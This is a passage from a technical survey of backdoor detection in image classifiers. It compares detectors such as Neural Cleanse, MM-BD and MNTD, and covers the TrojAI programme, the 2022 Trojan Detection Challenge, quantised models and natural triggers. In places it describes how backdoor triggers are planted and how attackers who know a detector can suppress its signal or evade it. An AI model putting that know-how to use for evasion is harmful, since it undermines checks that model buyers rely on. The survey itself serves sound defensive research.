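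Yu and colleagues also tested the method without the reference set, as a model-sharing website might. For each dataset and architecture, they mixed three backdoored models with between 11 and 25 clean ones, compared every model with the others and flagged the outliers. This flagged 51 of the 54 backdoored models and none of the 382 clean ones. They don't say whether they still used reference models to choose the indicators. A buyer with one suspect model has no such collection to compare it with.

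### What a fast verdict costs

Kolouri and colleagues used 800 reference models for their CIFAR-10 detector. If each takes 20 minutes to train, as the ten-class model in CEPA's tests did, training them all takes 11 days on one graphics card. Neural Cleanse, at 308 seconds per model, could examine about 3,100 models in that time. Training 50 reference models for a linear weight classifier would take 17 hours, in which Neural Cleanse could examine about 195 models. Training reference models therefore makes sense for a website that checks thousands of models with the same architecture, but rarely for a buyer who is checking only one.

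The reference models must also resemble the suspect model. A buyer may not know how the trainer prepared the data, how long training lasted or which network it started from, and each of these can change the weights. MNTD requires less similarity than the weight-based methods because it uses only the model's outputs and works with poor reference models trained on little data.

Query-based and weight-based detectors don't recover a trigger that the defender could test on real images. Reese and colleagues note that weight analysis gives only a probability, and suggest using it to screen models before searching the flagged ones for a trigger. Suppose a website has 10,000 ten-class models, 100 of them backdoored. With DFBScanner's rates on the full set, screening would flag about 97 of the backdoored models and 415 clean ones. Running Neural Cleanse on these 512 models would take 44 hours, compared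 with 36 days for all 10,000. The website would still need Neural Cleanse to clear most of the 415 clean models, and it would miss the three backdoored models that passed the screening.

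## What each detector assumes and what it misses

Buyers know how many clean images they have and whether they have the model's weights, but not how an attacker would insert a trigger or how many classes it would affect. They therefore have to choose a detector without knowing whether it suits the attack. The table lists what the main detectors assume.

| Detector | How the trigger changes the picture | Source classes | Clean pictures | Reference models | Weights |
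|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Small patch, opaque or blended | All except the target | About 5 to 10 per class | None | Yes |
| TABOR | Small, compact patch near the edge | All except the target | About 10 per class | None | Yes |
| Pairwise search | Small additive change | Any number | 10 or more per class | None | Yes |
| L-RED | Small additive change | Any number | 1 to 8 per class | None | Yes |
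| ABS | Patch or blend that acts through single neurons | All except the target | 1 per class | None | Yes |
| FeatureRE, UNICORN | Any change within set limits | All except the target | A few per class | None, though the limits may need tuning | Yes |
| CEPA | Any change with a common effect inside the network | One, or all except the target | About 10 per class | None | Yes |
| BAN | Any | Any number | About 50 per class | None | Yes |
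| MM-BD | Any | Any number | None | None | Yes |
| FreeEagle | Any | Any number | None | Clean and backdoored, to set the threshold | Yes |
| MNTD | As in the reference models | As in the reference models | 2% of a training set | Hundreds to thousands | No |
| Linear weight classifier | Similar to the reference models | Similar to the reference models | None for the check itself | About 50 | Yes |
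| DFBScanner | Any change that leaves traces in the final layer | Any number | None for the check itself | Clean models with the same classes | Final layer |

The detectors that compare a model's classes with each other also assume that most classes are clean. An entry of "any" in the table is also conditional. MM-BD, for example, works with any trigger, but only if the network has over-learned it.

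MM-BD's score depends only on the logits, but the published method searches for inputs by following gradients, which requires the weights. *ArcGen* (2025), which introduces a detector trained on reference models, nevertheless calls MM-BD a black-box method. For data such as text, where gradients may not work, Wang and colleagues suggest a genetic algorithm, which tries many inputs and varies the best ones. In principle, that would also let a defender run MM-BD on a model that returns only its logits.

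### Why a search for one kind of trigger misses another

An additive trigger changes a pixel by the same amount in every picture, whereas a patch gives the pixel the same final value. Suppose a patch sets a pixel to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. It raises the pixel by 0.7 in a picture where it was 0.2, and by 0.1 where it was 0.8, so no single added value can reproduce the patch in both pictures. Adding 1 would turn the pixel white in every picture, which could imitate a white patch, but the additive search looks for small changes and this one is large.

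Li and colleagues therefore group patches with warps, as triggers that change the pixels differently from picture to picture. They also consider running parallel searches, one for each embedding function, but reject the idea because an attacker who can edit digital images freely has unlimited ways to insert a trigger. A large collection of searches would take a lot of computation and still miss some.

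UNICORN learns an embedding function instead of requiring one to be chosen, but it still assumes that the trigger works on all classes. Li and colleagues point out that if the backdoor has a single source class, UNICORN may need two new networks for every ordered pair of classes, or 180 networks for a ten-class model.

### Seven detectors on the same models

Wang and colleagues tested how much these assumptions matter by running MM-BD and six other detectors on the same CIFAR-10 models. They trained 30 clean models and 300 backdoored ones, 30 for each combination of five triggers with either one or nine source classes. (Their text mentions ten models per combination, but the caption of their results says 30, and the percentages are possible only with 30.)

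The triggers were the patch from *BadNets*, a single-colour patch, a blended noise patch, a faint chessboard over the whole picture and a change to one pixel. The last two are additive. A detection counted only if the detector identified the right target class. TND in the table comes from the same paper as DF-TND but used five clean pictures per class. Each cell shows the number of backdoors found out of 30, first with nine source classes and then with one.

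| Detector | Clean models flagged | Patch | One-colour patch | Blended patch | Chessboard | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 13 | 29 / 28 | 23 / 27 | 10 / 11 | 30 / 20 | 11 / 17 |
| TABOR | 9 | 22 / 19 | 20 / 8 | 26 / 22 | 28 / 21 | 28 / 22 |
| ABS | 2 | 29 / 14 | 14 / 22 | 27 / 24 | 20 / 8 | 24 / 20 |
| MNTD | 8 | 25 / 25 | 9 / 9 | 26 / 23 | 18 / 23 | 2 / 3 |
| TND | 15 | 10 / 6 | 1 / 2 | 17 / 12 | 8 / 3 | 25 / 14 |
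| Pairwise search | 7 | 4 / 7 | 7 / 5 | 19 / 14 | 29 / 30 | 30 / 28 |
| MM-BD | 4 | 30 / 27 | 30 / 23 | 30 / 26 | 27 / 26 | 30 / 25 |

With nine source classes, Neural Cleanse found 96.7% of the patches but only 36.7% of the one-pixel triggers, which are additive. The pairwise search found 13.3% of the patches and all of the one-pixel triggers. MNTD, whose reference models contain patches and blends, found 83.3% of the patches and 6.7% of the one-pixel triggers. MM-BD found all the triggers of both types. Results on CIFAR-100 showed the same split between patches and additive triggers. Neural Cleanse found 28 of 30 patches and 12 of 30 one-pixel triggers, while a simplified pairwise search, which runs one search per target class, found 10 patches and 28 one-pixel triggers.

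These results fit the table of assumptions, but others don't. Neural Cleanse found all 30 chessboard backdoors with nine source classes, although they are additive and cover the whole picture. It found only 10 of the 30 blended patches, although its formula includes them. MNTD found only 9 of the 30 one-colour patches, although it had trained on many kinds of patch. The pairwise search did badly on both kinds of opaque patch, although Xiang and colleagues had claimed, based on what they called a proof of concept, that it could also detect patches. A detector is therefore more likely to find a backdoor that fits its assumptions, but it can still miss one.

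#### One source class

Wang and colleagues say that Neural Cleanse, TABOR, ABS and TND may easily fail when a backdoor has one source class. Their results support this for three of the four. Across all five triggers, TABOR found 124 of 150 backdoors with nine source classes and 92 with one. ABS fell from 114 to 88, and TND from 61 to 37. Neural Cleanse found 103 in both cases. With one source class, it found ten fewer backdoors with chessboard triggers, but this was offset by finding more with one-pixel triggers and one-colour patches.

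By contrast, in the earlier comparison by Xiang and colleagues, Neural Cleanse missed most of the chessboard triggers with one source class. The results may differ because a trigger can also affect other classes, and a search that pools all the classes can detect this. How much a trigger affects other classes probably depends on how heavily the attacker poisoned the data, so a buyer can't rely on this effect to reveal a backdoor.

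MM-BD makes no assumption about source classes, but the number of backdoors it detected fell from 147 of 150 in one group to 127 of 150 in the other. It still detected more backdoors than any other detector compared in each group.

#### Where MM-BD didn't win

ABS flagged two clean models and MM-BD flagged four, a difference too small to mean much. On chessboard backdoors, Neural Cleanse and the pairwise search each beat MM-BD in at least one of the two columns. The gap was larger on traffic signs, where MM-BD found 22 of 30 chessboard backdoors, Neural Cleanse and TABOR each found 27, and the pairwise search found all 30.

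A defender could also combine two detectors with complementary assumptions. Wang and colleagues combined ABS with the pairwise search, flagging a model if either detector did. The pair found 259 of the 300 CIFAR-10 backdoors, compared with 274 for MM-BD, but also flagged ten clean models. (That last figure must be slightly wrong, because the detectors separately flagged two and seven clean models, which makes nine at most.) The pair also needs 100 clean pictures per class.

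MM-BD was the fastest of the seven, at 27 seconds per CIFAR-10 model. ABS took 50 seconds, TABOR 58, the pairwise search 343 and TND 592. MNTD took 32 hours, nearly all of it spent on the reference models. With 200 classes, ABS took 14 minutes and TND almost 15 hours.

### How far to trust the comparison

The inventors of MM-BD, the winning detector, ran this comparison, and some of them had also invented the pairwise search. They used the original implementations with modest changes and chose the threshold that gave each competitor its best performance, while keeping MM-BD's p-value threshold at 0.05. But they don't say how they weighed detections against false alarms. A lower threshold produces more of both, so some of Neural Cleanse's 13 false alarms may result from a choice meant to help it.

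False alarms can explain only a few of Neural Cleanse's detections, though. If it flagged 43% of models at random and picked one of ten classes at random each time, it would name the right target in about 4% of all the models.

The paper reports percentages with a plus-or-minus figure, such as 86.7 ± 34.0 for 26 correct results in 30. These figures look like margins of error but aren't. They are the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome,

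$$\sqrt{0.867 \times 0.133} = 0.34,$$

which would stay about the same with 3,000 models. A 95% confidence interval for 26 out of 30 runs from roughly 69% to 96%. For the pairwise search's 4 patches out of 30, it runs from 4% to 31%, and for MM-BD's 30 out of 30, from 88% to 100%. The large differences in the table are therefore real for these models, but a gap of three or four detections could easily be chance.

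A bigger limitation is that Wang and colleagues used one network design per dataset, and all the CIFAR-10 models in the comparison were ResNet-18s. *ArcGen* tested MM-BD on several designs, all with patch backdoors, and found that its AUC ranged from about 0.94 down to about 0.45, which is no better than guessing. Although *ArcGen* proposes a competing detector, its tests used the kind of trigger that was easiest for MM-BD in the table above. The findings suggest that MM-BD's results on one network design may not hold for another.

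### Later tests by other groups

Most comparisons published since then also come from papers that introduce a new detector, and the new detector usually wins. *CLIP-Inspector*, for instance, reports that Neural Cleanse took six hours on a classifier built on CLIP and still performed worse than its own method. The tests in IARPA's TrojAI programme are a better independent check, because they scored several teams' detectors on models the teams hadn't seen.

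Accuracy can also make a detector look better than it is. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) scores detectors on whether they correctly label each class as attacked or clean, and finds that many have high accuracy but a low true positive rate. In a ten-class model with one target class, a detector that never flags anything is 90% accurate because it is right about the nine clean classes.

Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured the traces that ten attacks leave in the image, in the network's activations and in its weights, using four datasets and three types of network. Attacks that left small traces in one place often left large ones in another, and no attack family left small traces in all three places.

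On CIFAR-10, a colour-reduction trigger changed the pixels less than a fifth as much as a patch did, measured by the L2 norm (0.53 compared with 2.84). But in the network's activations, images with either trigger were about equally separate from clean ones. The silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and around 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.50 for colour reduction and 0.51 for the patch. This supports searching the activations when the pixels reveal little.

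One measure computed from the weights, an upper limit on how strongly any single channel of the network can amplify its input, did not reliably separate models with common patch backdoors from clean ones. On CIFAR-10 it was 6.59 for a model with a patch backdoor and 6.09 for a clean model, and on CIFAR-100 the backdoored model had the lower value. The measure was much higher, at 17.8, for an unusual attack in which the attacker had written the backdoor directly into the weights.

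However, a defender may not be able to find a trace that an experimenter can measure, since the silhouette score requires pictures with the real trigger. Small traces may also mean that the backdoor barely works. The warp trigger, for example, succeeded 98.5% of the time in a ResNet18 but only 22% of the time in a small vision transformer, where its traces in the activations were much smaller. Tajalli and colleagues warn against treating such a failed attack as a stealthy one.

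### Models stored at lower precision

Phones and cheap servers often run quantised models, which store weights as small integers instead of 32-bit numbers. In the simplest scheme, a weight $w$ stored with $b$ bits becomes

$$s \cdot \text{round}(w/s), \qquad s = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{b-1}-1} .$$

If the largest weight is 1.27, the steps are 0.01 wide with 8 bits, and a weight of 0.314 becomes 0.31. With 4 bits, the steps are 0.18 wide and the same weight becomes 0.36.

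*Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) tested five defences on two backdoored ResNet-18s, one for CIFAR-10 and one for traffic signs, each with a white 3-by-3-pixel square as its trigger. At full precision, the defences made two detections in ten attempts, both by Neural Cleanse. After 8-bit quantisation they made none, while the backdoors' success rate stayed above 99%. The reported drop to a 0% detection rate therefore comes entirely from one detector's results on two models.

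Neural Cleanse is also the only one of the five designed to inspect a finished model for a backdoor. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for poisoned pictures in training data, STRIP checks pictures as they arrive, and Fine-Pruning repairs a model by removing neurons that clean pictures don't activate. Pandey and Ye turned each of these four into a test of the whole model, but they gave every defence only the model and a set of clean pictures. Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and STRIP therefore had no poisoned pictures to find. These three failed at full precision too, so their failure isn't evidence about the effect of quantisation.

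#### The model or the gradient?

In the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse recovered a trigger of size 215.6 for the target class, compared with a median of 282.1. The MAD was 15.4, which gives an anomaly index of 2.9. In the 8-bit model, the recovered triggers for all the classes had a size of exactly 27.9, so no class stood out.

Pandey and Ye suggest that quantisation creates flat regions where gradients give little guidance, so the searches for all classes end at the same poor solution. A simpler explanation is that no gradient passed back through the network. PyTorch's *Quantization*, the documentation for the software they used, states that "only the forward pass is supported for quantized operators". Such a model can classify pictures, but it can't compute the gradients needed to work out how to change a pixel to raise a class's score. The penalty on the trigger's size doesn't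 depend on the network, so it would still work and would shrink the trigger in the same way for every class, producing ten identical sizes.

Two other details support this explanation. Pandey and Ye used dynamic quantisation, which, according to PyTorch, covers linear layers but not convolutions. The only linear layer in a ResNet-18 is the final one, and this mode leaves the weights in the other layers unchanged. Quantisation therefore seems to have changed only the final layer, which would also explain why the accuracy and the attack success rate stayed the same to the first decimal. Such a small change is unlikely to have erased every difference between the classes, but a final layer without a backward pass would stop the gradient from reaching the earlier layers.

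They also tested 4-bit weights, which they simulated by rounding the weights and converting them back to floating-point numbers so that gradients could flow as usual. The trigger sizes again differed between classes, and Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in the traffic-sign model. This suggests that low precision itself does not defeat the search, because if it did, 4 bits should have been worse than 8. Neural Cleanse failed on CIFAR-10, where the rounding had cut the model's accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7%.

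The blocked gradient is therefore the more likely cause, though Pandey and Ye didn't test it directly. They could test it by converting the 8-bit weights back to ordinary numbers, as they did with the 4-bit ones, and running Neural Cleanse again. Their search may also have worked poorly from the start. The true trigger covers nine pixels, or 27 values if each colour counts separately, so the recovered trigger, at 215.6, is much larger than the smallest pattern that works.

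Pandey and Ye advise defenders to run detectors before quantising a model. This is sensible but not enough, because other researchers have shown that an attacker can create a backdoor that stays dormant until someone quantises the model. A defender who has the quantised weights should also convert them back to floating point and test that version. If the model is sealed inside an app, only detectors that work from its outputs, such as MNTD, can check it.

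### Attackers who know the detector

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the attackers all only poisoned the training data and did nothing to avoid detection. An attacker who controls the training and knows which statistic a detector uses can suppress that statistic, with some loss of accuracy and some extra computation.

An attack may also evade a detector it wasn't designed to defeat. Yang and colleagues tested ten models backdoored with a published attack designed against a different kind of defence. MM-BD detected none of them, and adding CSO raised its detection rate to 40%.

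The value of a negative result therefore depends on what the buyer is worried about. The published detection rates are a reasonable guide if the trainer is honest but collected pictures from strangers, because the attacker then probably had no control over the training. If the buyer distrusts the trainer, those rates could be far too high.

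## Hidden-model tests in the TrojAI programme

Most of the comparisons so far came from researchers who trained the test models themselves and had their own detector to promote. In IARPA's TrojAI programme, research teams built the detectors, and a separate group of evaluators, including the US standards agency NIST, trained the test models and ran the detectors on them.

IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, began it in 2020 and published the final report in January 2026. The evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor. The five detection rounds on image classifiers used 6,479 models. Many of the others were language models, malware detectors or game-playing agents.

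### How a round worked

In each round, the evaluators divided their models into three groups, including training models and test models. They published the training models, with labels showing which ones had a backdoor, so that teams could build and tune their detectors. They kept the test models on NIST's machines. Each team submitted its detector as a sealed software package, and the server ran it on the test models without internet access or human help. Reese and colleagues explain that if teams had received the test models, people could have solved some cases by inspecting them by hand.

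A team could submit a new version of its detector roughly every 12 hours and see its score each time. It could therefore raise its score by trial and error, without the detector becoming better at finding backdoors in other models. To check for this, the evaluators kept a third group, the holdout models, which they used only occasionally.

The image classifiers in these rounds recognised traffic signs. In the early rounds, the evaluators pasted a sign onto a street photograph and added a trigger, such as a red polygon, to the sign or the background. Other triggers changed the colour of the whole picture, as an Instagram filter does, so a search for a compact patch is likely to miss them.

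Some backdoors affected every class, and others only one source class. A single model could have up to four triggers, each with its own source and target. Some triggers worked only in the right colour or in the right part of the picture. To teach a model such a condition, the evaluators also trained it on correctly labelled pictures that had the trigger on a class it was not meant to affect. This should reduce the trigger's unintended effect on other classes, which helped Neural Cleanse find some single-source backdoors in other tests.

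The evaluators also varied the network design and the number of classes. In the September 2022 round, the models were ResNets, MobileNets and vision transformers, and each had between 10 and 120 classes.

False alarms were a problem throughout the programme, because a badly trained network that often mistakes one class for another can look as if it has a backdoor. The evaluators therefore aimed for high accuracy and tried to make the models resistant to adversarial examples, though the Purdue University team says the August 2020 models were not trained for such resistance. These measures made the test a better measure of backdoor detection, but probably also made it easier than a buyer's task, since a purchased model may be mediocre.

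### Two scores and a pass mark

Detectors had to report a probability that each model had a backdoor. The programme first ranked them by cross-entropy. With $p_n$ for the reported probability and $c_n$ equal to 1 if model $n$ has a backdoor and 0 if it doesn't, the cross-entropy over $N$ models is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[c_n \log p_n + (1-c_n)\log(1-p_n)\Big].$$

Lower scores are better. A detector that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.69, and the pass mark in the earlier rounds was half that, 0.345.

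Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a detector is right about 90% of models. If it assigns 90% probability to every verdict, its cross-entropy is 0.33 and it passes. If it assigns 99% instead, its cross-entropy is 0.47 and it fails. Teams learned to keep their probabilities away from 0 and 1, and spent a lot of time adjusting them. The programme later made the AUC its main score, because the AUC depends only on how the detector ranks the models.

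### Results on image classifiers

The final report lists trigger-inversion results for three teams, from Purdue, SRI and Indiana University Bloomington. Each cell shows the AUC followed by the cross-entropy, and a dash means the list has no result for that team.

| Round | Training models | Test models | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 / 0.30 | – | – |
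| August 2020 | 1,104 | 144 | 0.91 / 0.34 | 0.88 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 6.19 |
| December 2020 | 1,008 | 288 | 0.92 / 0.32 | 0.91 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 1.54 |
| February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 0.90 / 0.32 | 0.93 / 0.34 | 0.61 / 1.35 |
| September 2022 | 288 | 216 | – | 0.86 / 0.48 | – |

Purdue passed in all four of its rounds and SRI in one. Indiana's detector had a cross-entropy of 6.19, far worse than guessing, although it ranked the models better than chance, with an AUC of 0.71. A cross-entropy that high would result if 30% of the verdicts were wrong and the detector had given the right answer a probability of about one in a billion in each of those cases.

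The small differences between the leading teams mean little. With 100 test models, the 95% confidence interval for an AUC of 0.91 extends about 0.06 in each direction, and with 288 models it still extends about 0.035.

A detector with an AUC of 0.91 could also miss many backdoors if a buyer needs a low false positive rate. If the scores of clean and backdoored models were normally distributed with equal variance, the detector would find about 60% of the backdoors at a false positive rate of 5%, and only about a third at 1%.

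Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion achieved acceptable scores in 17 of 24 detection rounds, counting all types of model. "Acceptable" is a loose standard, since one of the 17 rounds has an AUC of 0.71 and a cross-entropy of 0.65, barely better than guessing. At least one team met the stricter cross-entropy threshold of 0.345 in 15 of the 17.

#### Trigger inversion also used the labelled models

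Neural Cleanse detects backdoors by comparing the classes of one model, but some of TrojAI's trigger searches also relied on the training models. SRI's TopoTrigger, for example, searches for several different triggers per model and favours patterns made of few separate pieces. It then measures the shape and colour of each recovered pattern and how well the pattern changes the model's predictions. A second classifier, trained on labelled clean and backdoored models, uses these measurements to classify the model as clean or backdoored.

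TopoTrigger's accuracy rose by about 10% with each tenfold increase in the number of labelled models. A buyer could run the same search on a single model but, without labelled examples, could not learn which recovered patterns indicate a backdoor.

#### Where weight analysis did better

In the September 2022 round, Huster and colleagues' linear classifier of model weights achieved the best image results, with an AUC of 0.99 and a cross-entropy of 0.10. SRI's trigger inversion had an AUC of 0.86 and a cross-entropy of 0.48.

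The linear classifier's AUC was 0.96 for MobileNets, 1.00 for ResNets and 0.98 for vision transformers, so it didn't get worse on the larger networks. This seems to contradict the programme's general finding that weight analysis works best on small models and that trigger inversion's performance declined less as models grew. The classifier probably did well on larger networks because the trainers had adapted public pre-trained networks, so it could subtract the original weights.

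Weight analysis doesn't always work on such models. SRI's classifier based on histograms of weights and eigenvalues had an AUC of 0.68 in the same round, and its cross-entropy of 0.75 was worse than if it had given every model a 50% probability of having a backdoor.

The number of training models also complicates the evidence on model size. A backdoor detector using layer statistics had an AUC of 0.99 in two rounds that tested small malware-detection networks, with 120 training models per round. In a third malware round, which used larger networks (ResNets) and gave the detector only 48 models to learn from, its AUC was 0.72. It is unclear from these scores which change mattered more.

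Reese and colleagues suggest that backdoors use weights that a network doesn't need. If so, detection should depend on the difficulty of the task as well as the network's size. A network that needs nearly all its weights for a difficult task has few to spare for a backdoor, so a backdoor should be easier to detect. Their finding that detection weakened as networks grew fits this. But they also point out that backdoors may be easier to detect in ResNets than in VGG networks, so a comparison across designs doesn't isolate the effect of capacity.

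### What happened when the models became more varied

Two rounds on object detectors, which locate and label several objects in one picture, show how much a backdoor detector can depend on its example models. The August 2022 round used two network designs and one dataset. The linear weight classifier and Purdue's trigger inversion both reached an AUC of 0.96. The February 2023 round used several datasets and more designs. Purdue's score fell only to 0.93, but the linear classifier's fell to 0.52, about the same as guessing. Layer statistics scored 0.75.

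Trigger inversion stayed accurate when adapted from image classifiers to object detectors, but it needed a new search method to finish in time. The August round allowed ten minutes per model, while adapted versions of ABS and Neural Cleanse took 50 hours on average, because an object detector has many more boxes and class pairs to search. Purdue's ODSCAN starts with all the candidates and gradually drops the less promising ones, which cut the time to a few hundred seconds.

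### Detectors that learned the round

The evaluators tested how well detectors transferred between rounds by running the submissions from the August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 rounds on the models from all three rounds. The task in each round was traffic-sign classification.

Detectors generally did best on the round their teams had built them for. The August 2020 submissions from the team that included Purdue did well on August's models, but had little success on December's and did poorly on those of February 2021. Several of the team's December submissions also worked on August's models, but none worked well on February's. Some of its February submissions did well on February's and August's models, and reasonably well on December's. SRI's February submissions did well only on February's models.

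Reese and colleagues see the Purdue team's progress as a success for the programme, because the team's later detectors covered more kinds of model. But by February 2021, the team had seen labelled models from the two earlier rounds. A buyer's model is more like one from a future round, and the August and December detectors did poorly on later models.

The evaluators also compared scores on the training, test and holdout models of the February 2021 round. Three early submissions from the Purdue team did very well on the training models and poorly on the other two groups, which indicates that they overfitted the published examples. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the test and holdout models, and passed the round. SRI's last submission also did worse on the training models and better on the other two groups.

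None of the teams examined did much better on the test models than on the holdout models. The repeated submissions therefore don't seem to have inflated the test scores, which makes the results in the table above credible for models produced in the same way.

### Which properties of a model cause mistakes

A buyer would like to know which kinds of model a detector gets wrong. The evaluators tried to find out which properties of the models affected the detectors' accuracy. Each round recorded about 50 of these properties on average, such as the network design and details of the trigger.

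They selected detectors with a cross-entropy below 0.5 and an AUC of at least 0.85 that had processed more than half of a round's models. For each detector, they trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about a model's properties, to predict how the detector would perform on that model. They then calculated Shapley values, which divide each of the tree's predictions among the properties that contributed to it. The average size of a property's Shapley values over all the models is an estimate of how much that property shifts the detector's accuracy.

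The main difficulty was the number of possible combinations of model properties. For the February 2021 round, the properties the evaluators controlled allowed about 900 million different models, and they had only about 300 to analyse. A simple image classifier took five to ten hours to train, so training every combination on one graphics card would take more than half a million years.

Three hundred models can show the average effect of one property without covering every combination, if the other properties are evenly distributed, but they can't show how most properties interact. Reese and colleagues say their data weren't balanced enough and that they would need to train more models to confirm their conclusions. They had earlier looked for properties that varied with the detectors' errors, and the decision trees didn't reproduce those findings. The choice of analysis can therefore change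 which properties appear to matter, and a buyer shouldn't rely on a list of "safe" network designs drawn from such data.

### Combining kinds of evidence

Trigger inversion and weight analysis can fail on different models, so using both might help. SRI tried one combination in the September 2022 round. It put candidate triggers into images, calculated the gradients of the network's response with respect to its weights, and gave histograms of these gradients to a classifier. Compared with using the weights alone, this raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.90 and lowered the cross-entropy from 0.75 to 0.41.

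The same method had an AUC of 0.51 on the varied object detectors of February 2023. Reese and colleagues suggest that the candidate triggers may have failed to activate the backdoors, or that the different types of trigger left inconsistent traces. SRI achieved an AUC of 0.76 there by recording which classes the network confused when a candidate trigger was present. A combination can therefore help a lot in one round and not at all in another, and SRI needed labelled models to find out whether it helped.

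### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

A shorter public competition, held with the NeurIPS conference in 2022, used a similar design. The organisers, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, asked on its website, *Trojan Detection Challenge*, how hard it is to find a function that an attacker has tried to hide. For the detection task, they trained 3,000 networks and divided them equally into training, validation and test groups (*The Trojan Detection Challenge*, 2023). Half the networks had a backdoor, with either a patch or a blended trigger that made the network assign images of any class to one target class.

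Equal numbers of the networks were trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. The organisers had made the backdoors harder to find than standard ones. Huster and colleagues later used the labelled networks to test the effect of sorting weights. According to CodaLab's submission page, *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), teams could test their detectors on the validation networks up to five times a day from July, and the final test began in October.

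| Detector | AUC, detection task | AUC, final round |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 0.9998 | 1.000 |
| Third-best entry | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.737 | 0.603 |
| MNTD | 0.634 | 0.498 |
| ABS | 0.629 | 0.490 |

The test group of 1,000 networks contains 250,000 pairs of one clean and one backdoored network, and the winning team, Exness, ranked only about 50 of these pairs in the wrong order. Exness calculated simple statistics for each layer's weights and trained a simple model on them, which worked well for the MNIST and CIFAR networks. Most winning teams used different methods for different datasets and network designs. Mazeika and colleagues don't report how much this helped, but it requires a defender to know which method suits the model being tested.

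For the final round, the organisers trained another 1,000 MNIST networks with a method that a competing team had designed to evade detection. The three established detectors did worse than before, but two teams ranked every network correctly. One of them, from Indiana University Bloomington, trained a deep classifier directly on the weights. A backdoor that evades the known detectors can therefore still be easy for a new detector trained on suitable examples to find.

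Detecting a backdoor was much easier than locating its trigger. In a separate task, teams had to mark the location and shape of the trigger patch. The score was the area shared by the predicted and true patches, divided by the total area they covered together. The best team scored 28.4%, compared with 6.6% for Neural Cleanse.

### A buyer with one unfamiliar model

TrojAI and the 2022 challenge kept the test models secret but disclosed how they were made. Teams had hundreds of labelled networks from the same source, with the same kinds of task, design and trigger. In the 2022 challenge, they could also use the networks' training images. A near-perfect score under these conditions shows that the backdoors left traces a detector can learn to recognise. A buyer with a model from another source would still not know how to recognise the traces in it.

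Neural Cleanse's AUC of 0.737 in the challenge may be closer to what a buyer without examples could expect, but it is an imperfect guide because the organisers had made those backdoors harder to find, which an ordinary attacker might not do. The experiment closest to the buyer's situation tested TrojAI's early detectors on models from later rounds, but those models also classified traffic signs.

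With language models, TrojAI moved closer to the buyer's situation by releasing fewer training models over time, in some cases only one clean and one backdoored model. But every detection round on image classifiers had at least 288 labelled examples, so these rounds provide little evidence about detection with one example or none.

The reported probabilities don't apply to models from other sources either, because about half the test models had a backdoor. If only one in 100 of the models available to a buyer has one, a well-calibrated 90% probability of a backdoor in the test corresponds to about 8% for the buyer.

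If a buyer's classifier has the same design and pre-trained starting point as one of TrojAI's published groups of models, the buyer could use that group as reference models, and the hidden-test scores would be a reasonable guide. Other buyers have to use detectors that compare the classes of a single model, but most of the leading hidden-test scores come from detectors that had much more information.

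## Triggers in clean models and what can be guaranteed

Many networks that nobody attacked have natural triggers, small patterns that make the network assign many different images to one class. Detectors can mistake these for planted triggers, so buyers need to know how common natural triggers are and how well they work.

### Natural triggers in downloaded models

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for natural triggers in 56 normally trained models from the internet, 40 of them image classifiers. They counted a trigger only if it was no larger than a planted trigger of the same kind. In one ImageNet classifier, they found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture. Pasting it onto the 50,000 validation pictures made the network assign 93.8% of them to a single class. For comparison, the planted patch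 in a published attack on an ImageNet model covered 4.6% of the picture.

The table shows their results for 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers. For each classifier and kind of trigger, they tried five or six target classes and reported the highest success rate, so a randomly chosen class would usually be harder to reach.

| Kind of natural trigger | Average success rate | Lowest of the 20 models | Highest of the 20 models |
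|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 88% | 76% | 96% |
| Blended | 86% | 61% | 99.9% |
| Colour filter | 68% | 30% | 94% |
| Image-specific | 58% | 37% | 82% |
| Warp | 32% | 19% | 46% |

A patch that works on most pictures is therefore weak evidence of an attack, but a warp that does is better evidence, because the search found no natural warp that worked on even half the pictures. The search probably didn't miss such warps, since it recovered planted ones. Tao and colleagues think natural warps are rare because real pictures don't contain such distortions.

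One study traces most natural triggers to the training data. The researchers searched for patterns that worked on three networks at once, then tested them on other networks trained on the same dataset. Most of the patterns still worked more than 70% of the time, even though the networks had different designs, probably because the networks had all learned the same misleading details from the training images.

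Tao and colleagues' own searches found 315 natural triggers in the 56 models, whereas Neural Cleanse found 24 and ABS found 53. They treat the lower numbers as a weakness of the older detectors. But for a buyer who wants to know whether someone attacked the model, each of the 24 triggers Neural Cleanse found is a potential false alarm.

### Natural triggers in TrojAI's models

Reese and colleagues describe how the TrojAI evaluators identified the clean test models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in most rounds. In the five rounds on image classifiers, they made up 27 of 518, or about 5%.

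Detectors can agree on a false alarm for reasons other than a natural trigger. To look for a cause, the evaluators compared the flagged models with 10,000 random groups of clean models. The only difference that stood out in the February 2021 round was that the flagged models had tended to receive stronger adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small changes designed to fool it.

This is surprising, because Tao and colleagues found that adversarial training makes natural triggers somewhat weaker. At the strongest setting they tried, the smallest patch that worked was larger than their limit, though the network's accuracy also fell from 76% to 56%. The models that TrojAI's detectors wrongly flagged may therefore have had some other problem. The difference could also be due to chance, since the evaluators tested a list of properties, each with a 5% probability of standing out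 by accident.

#### Optimised patches on traffic signs

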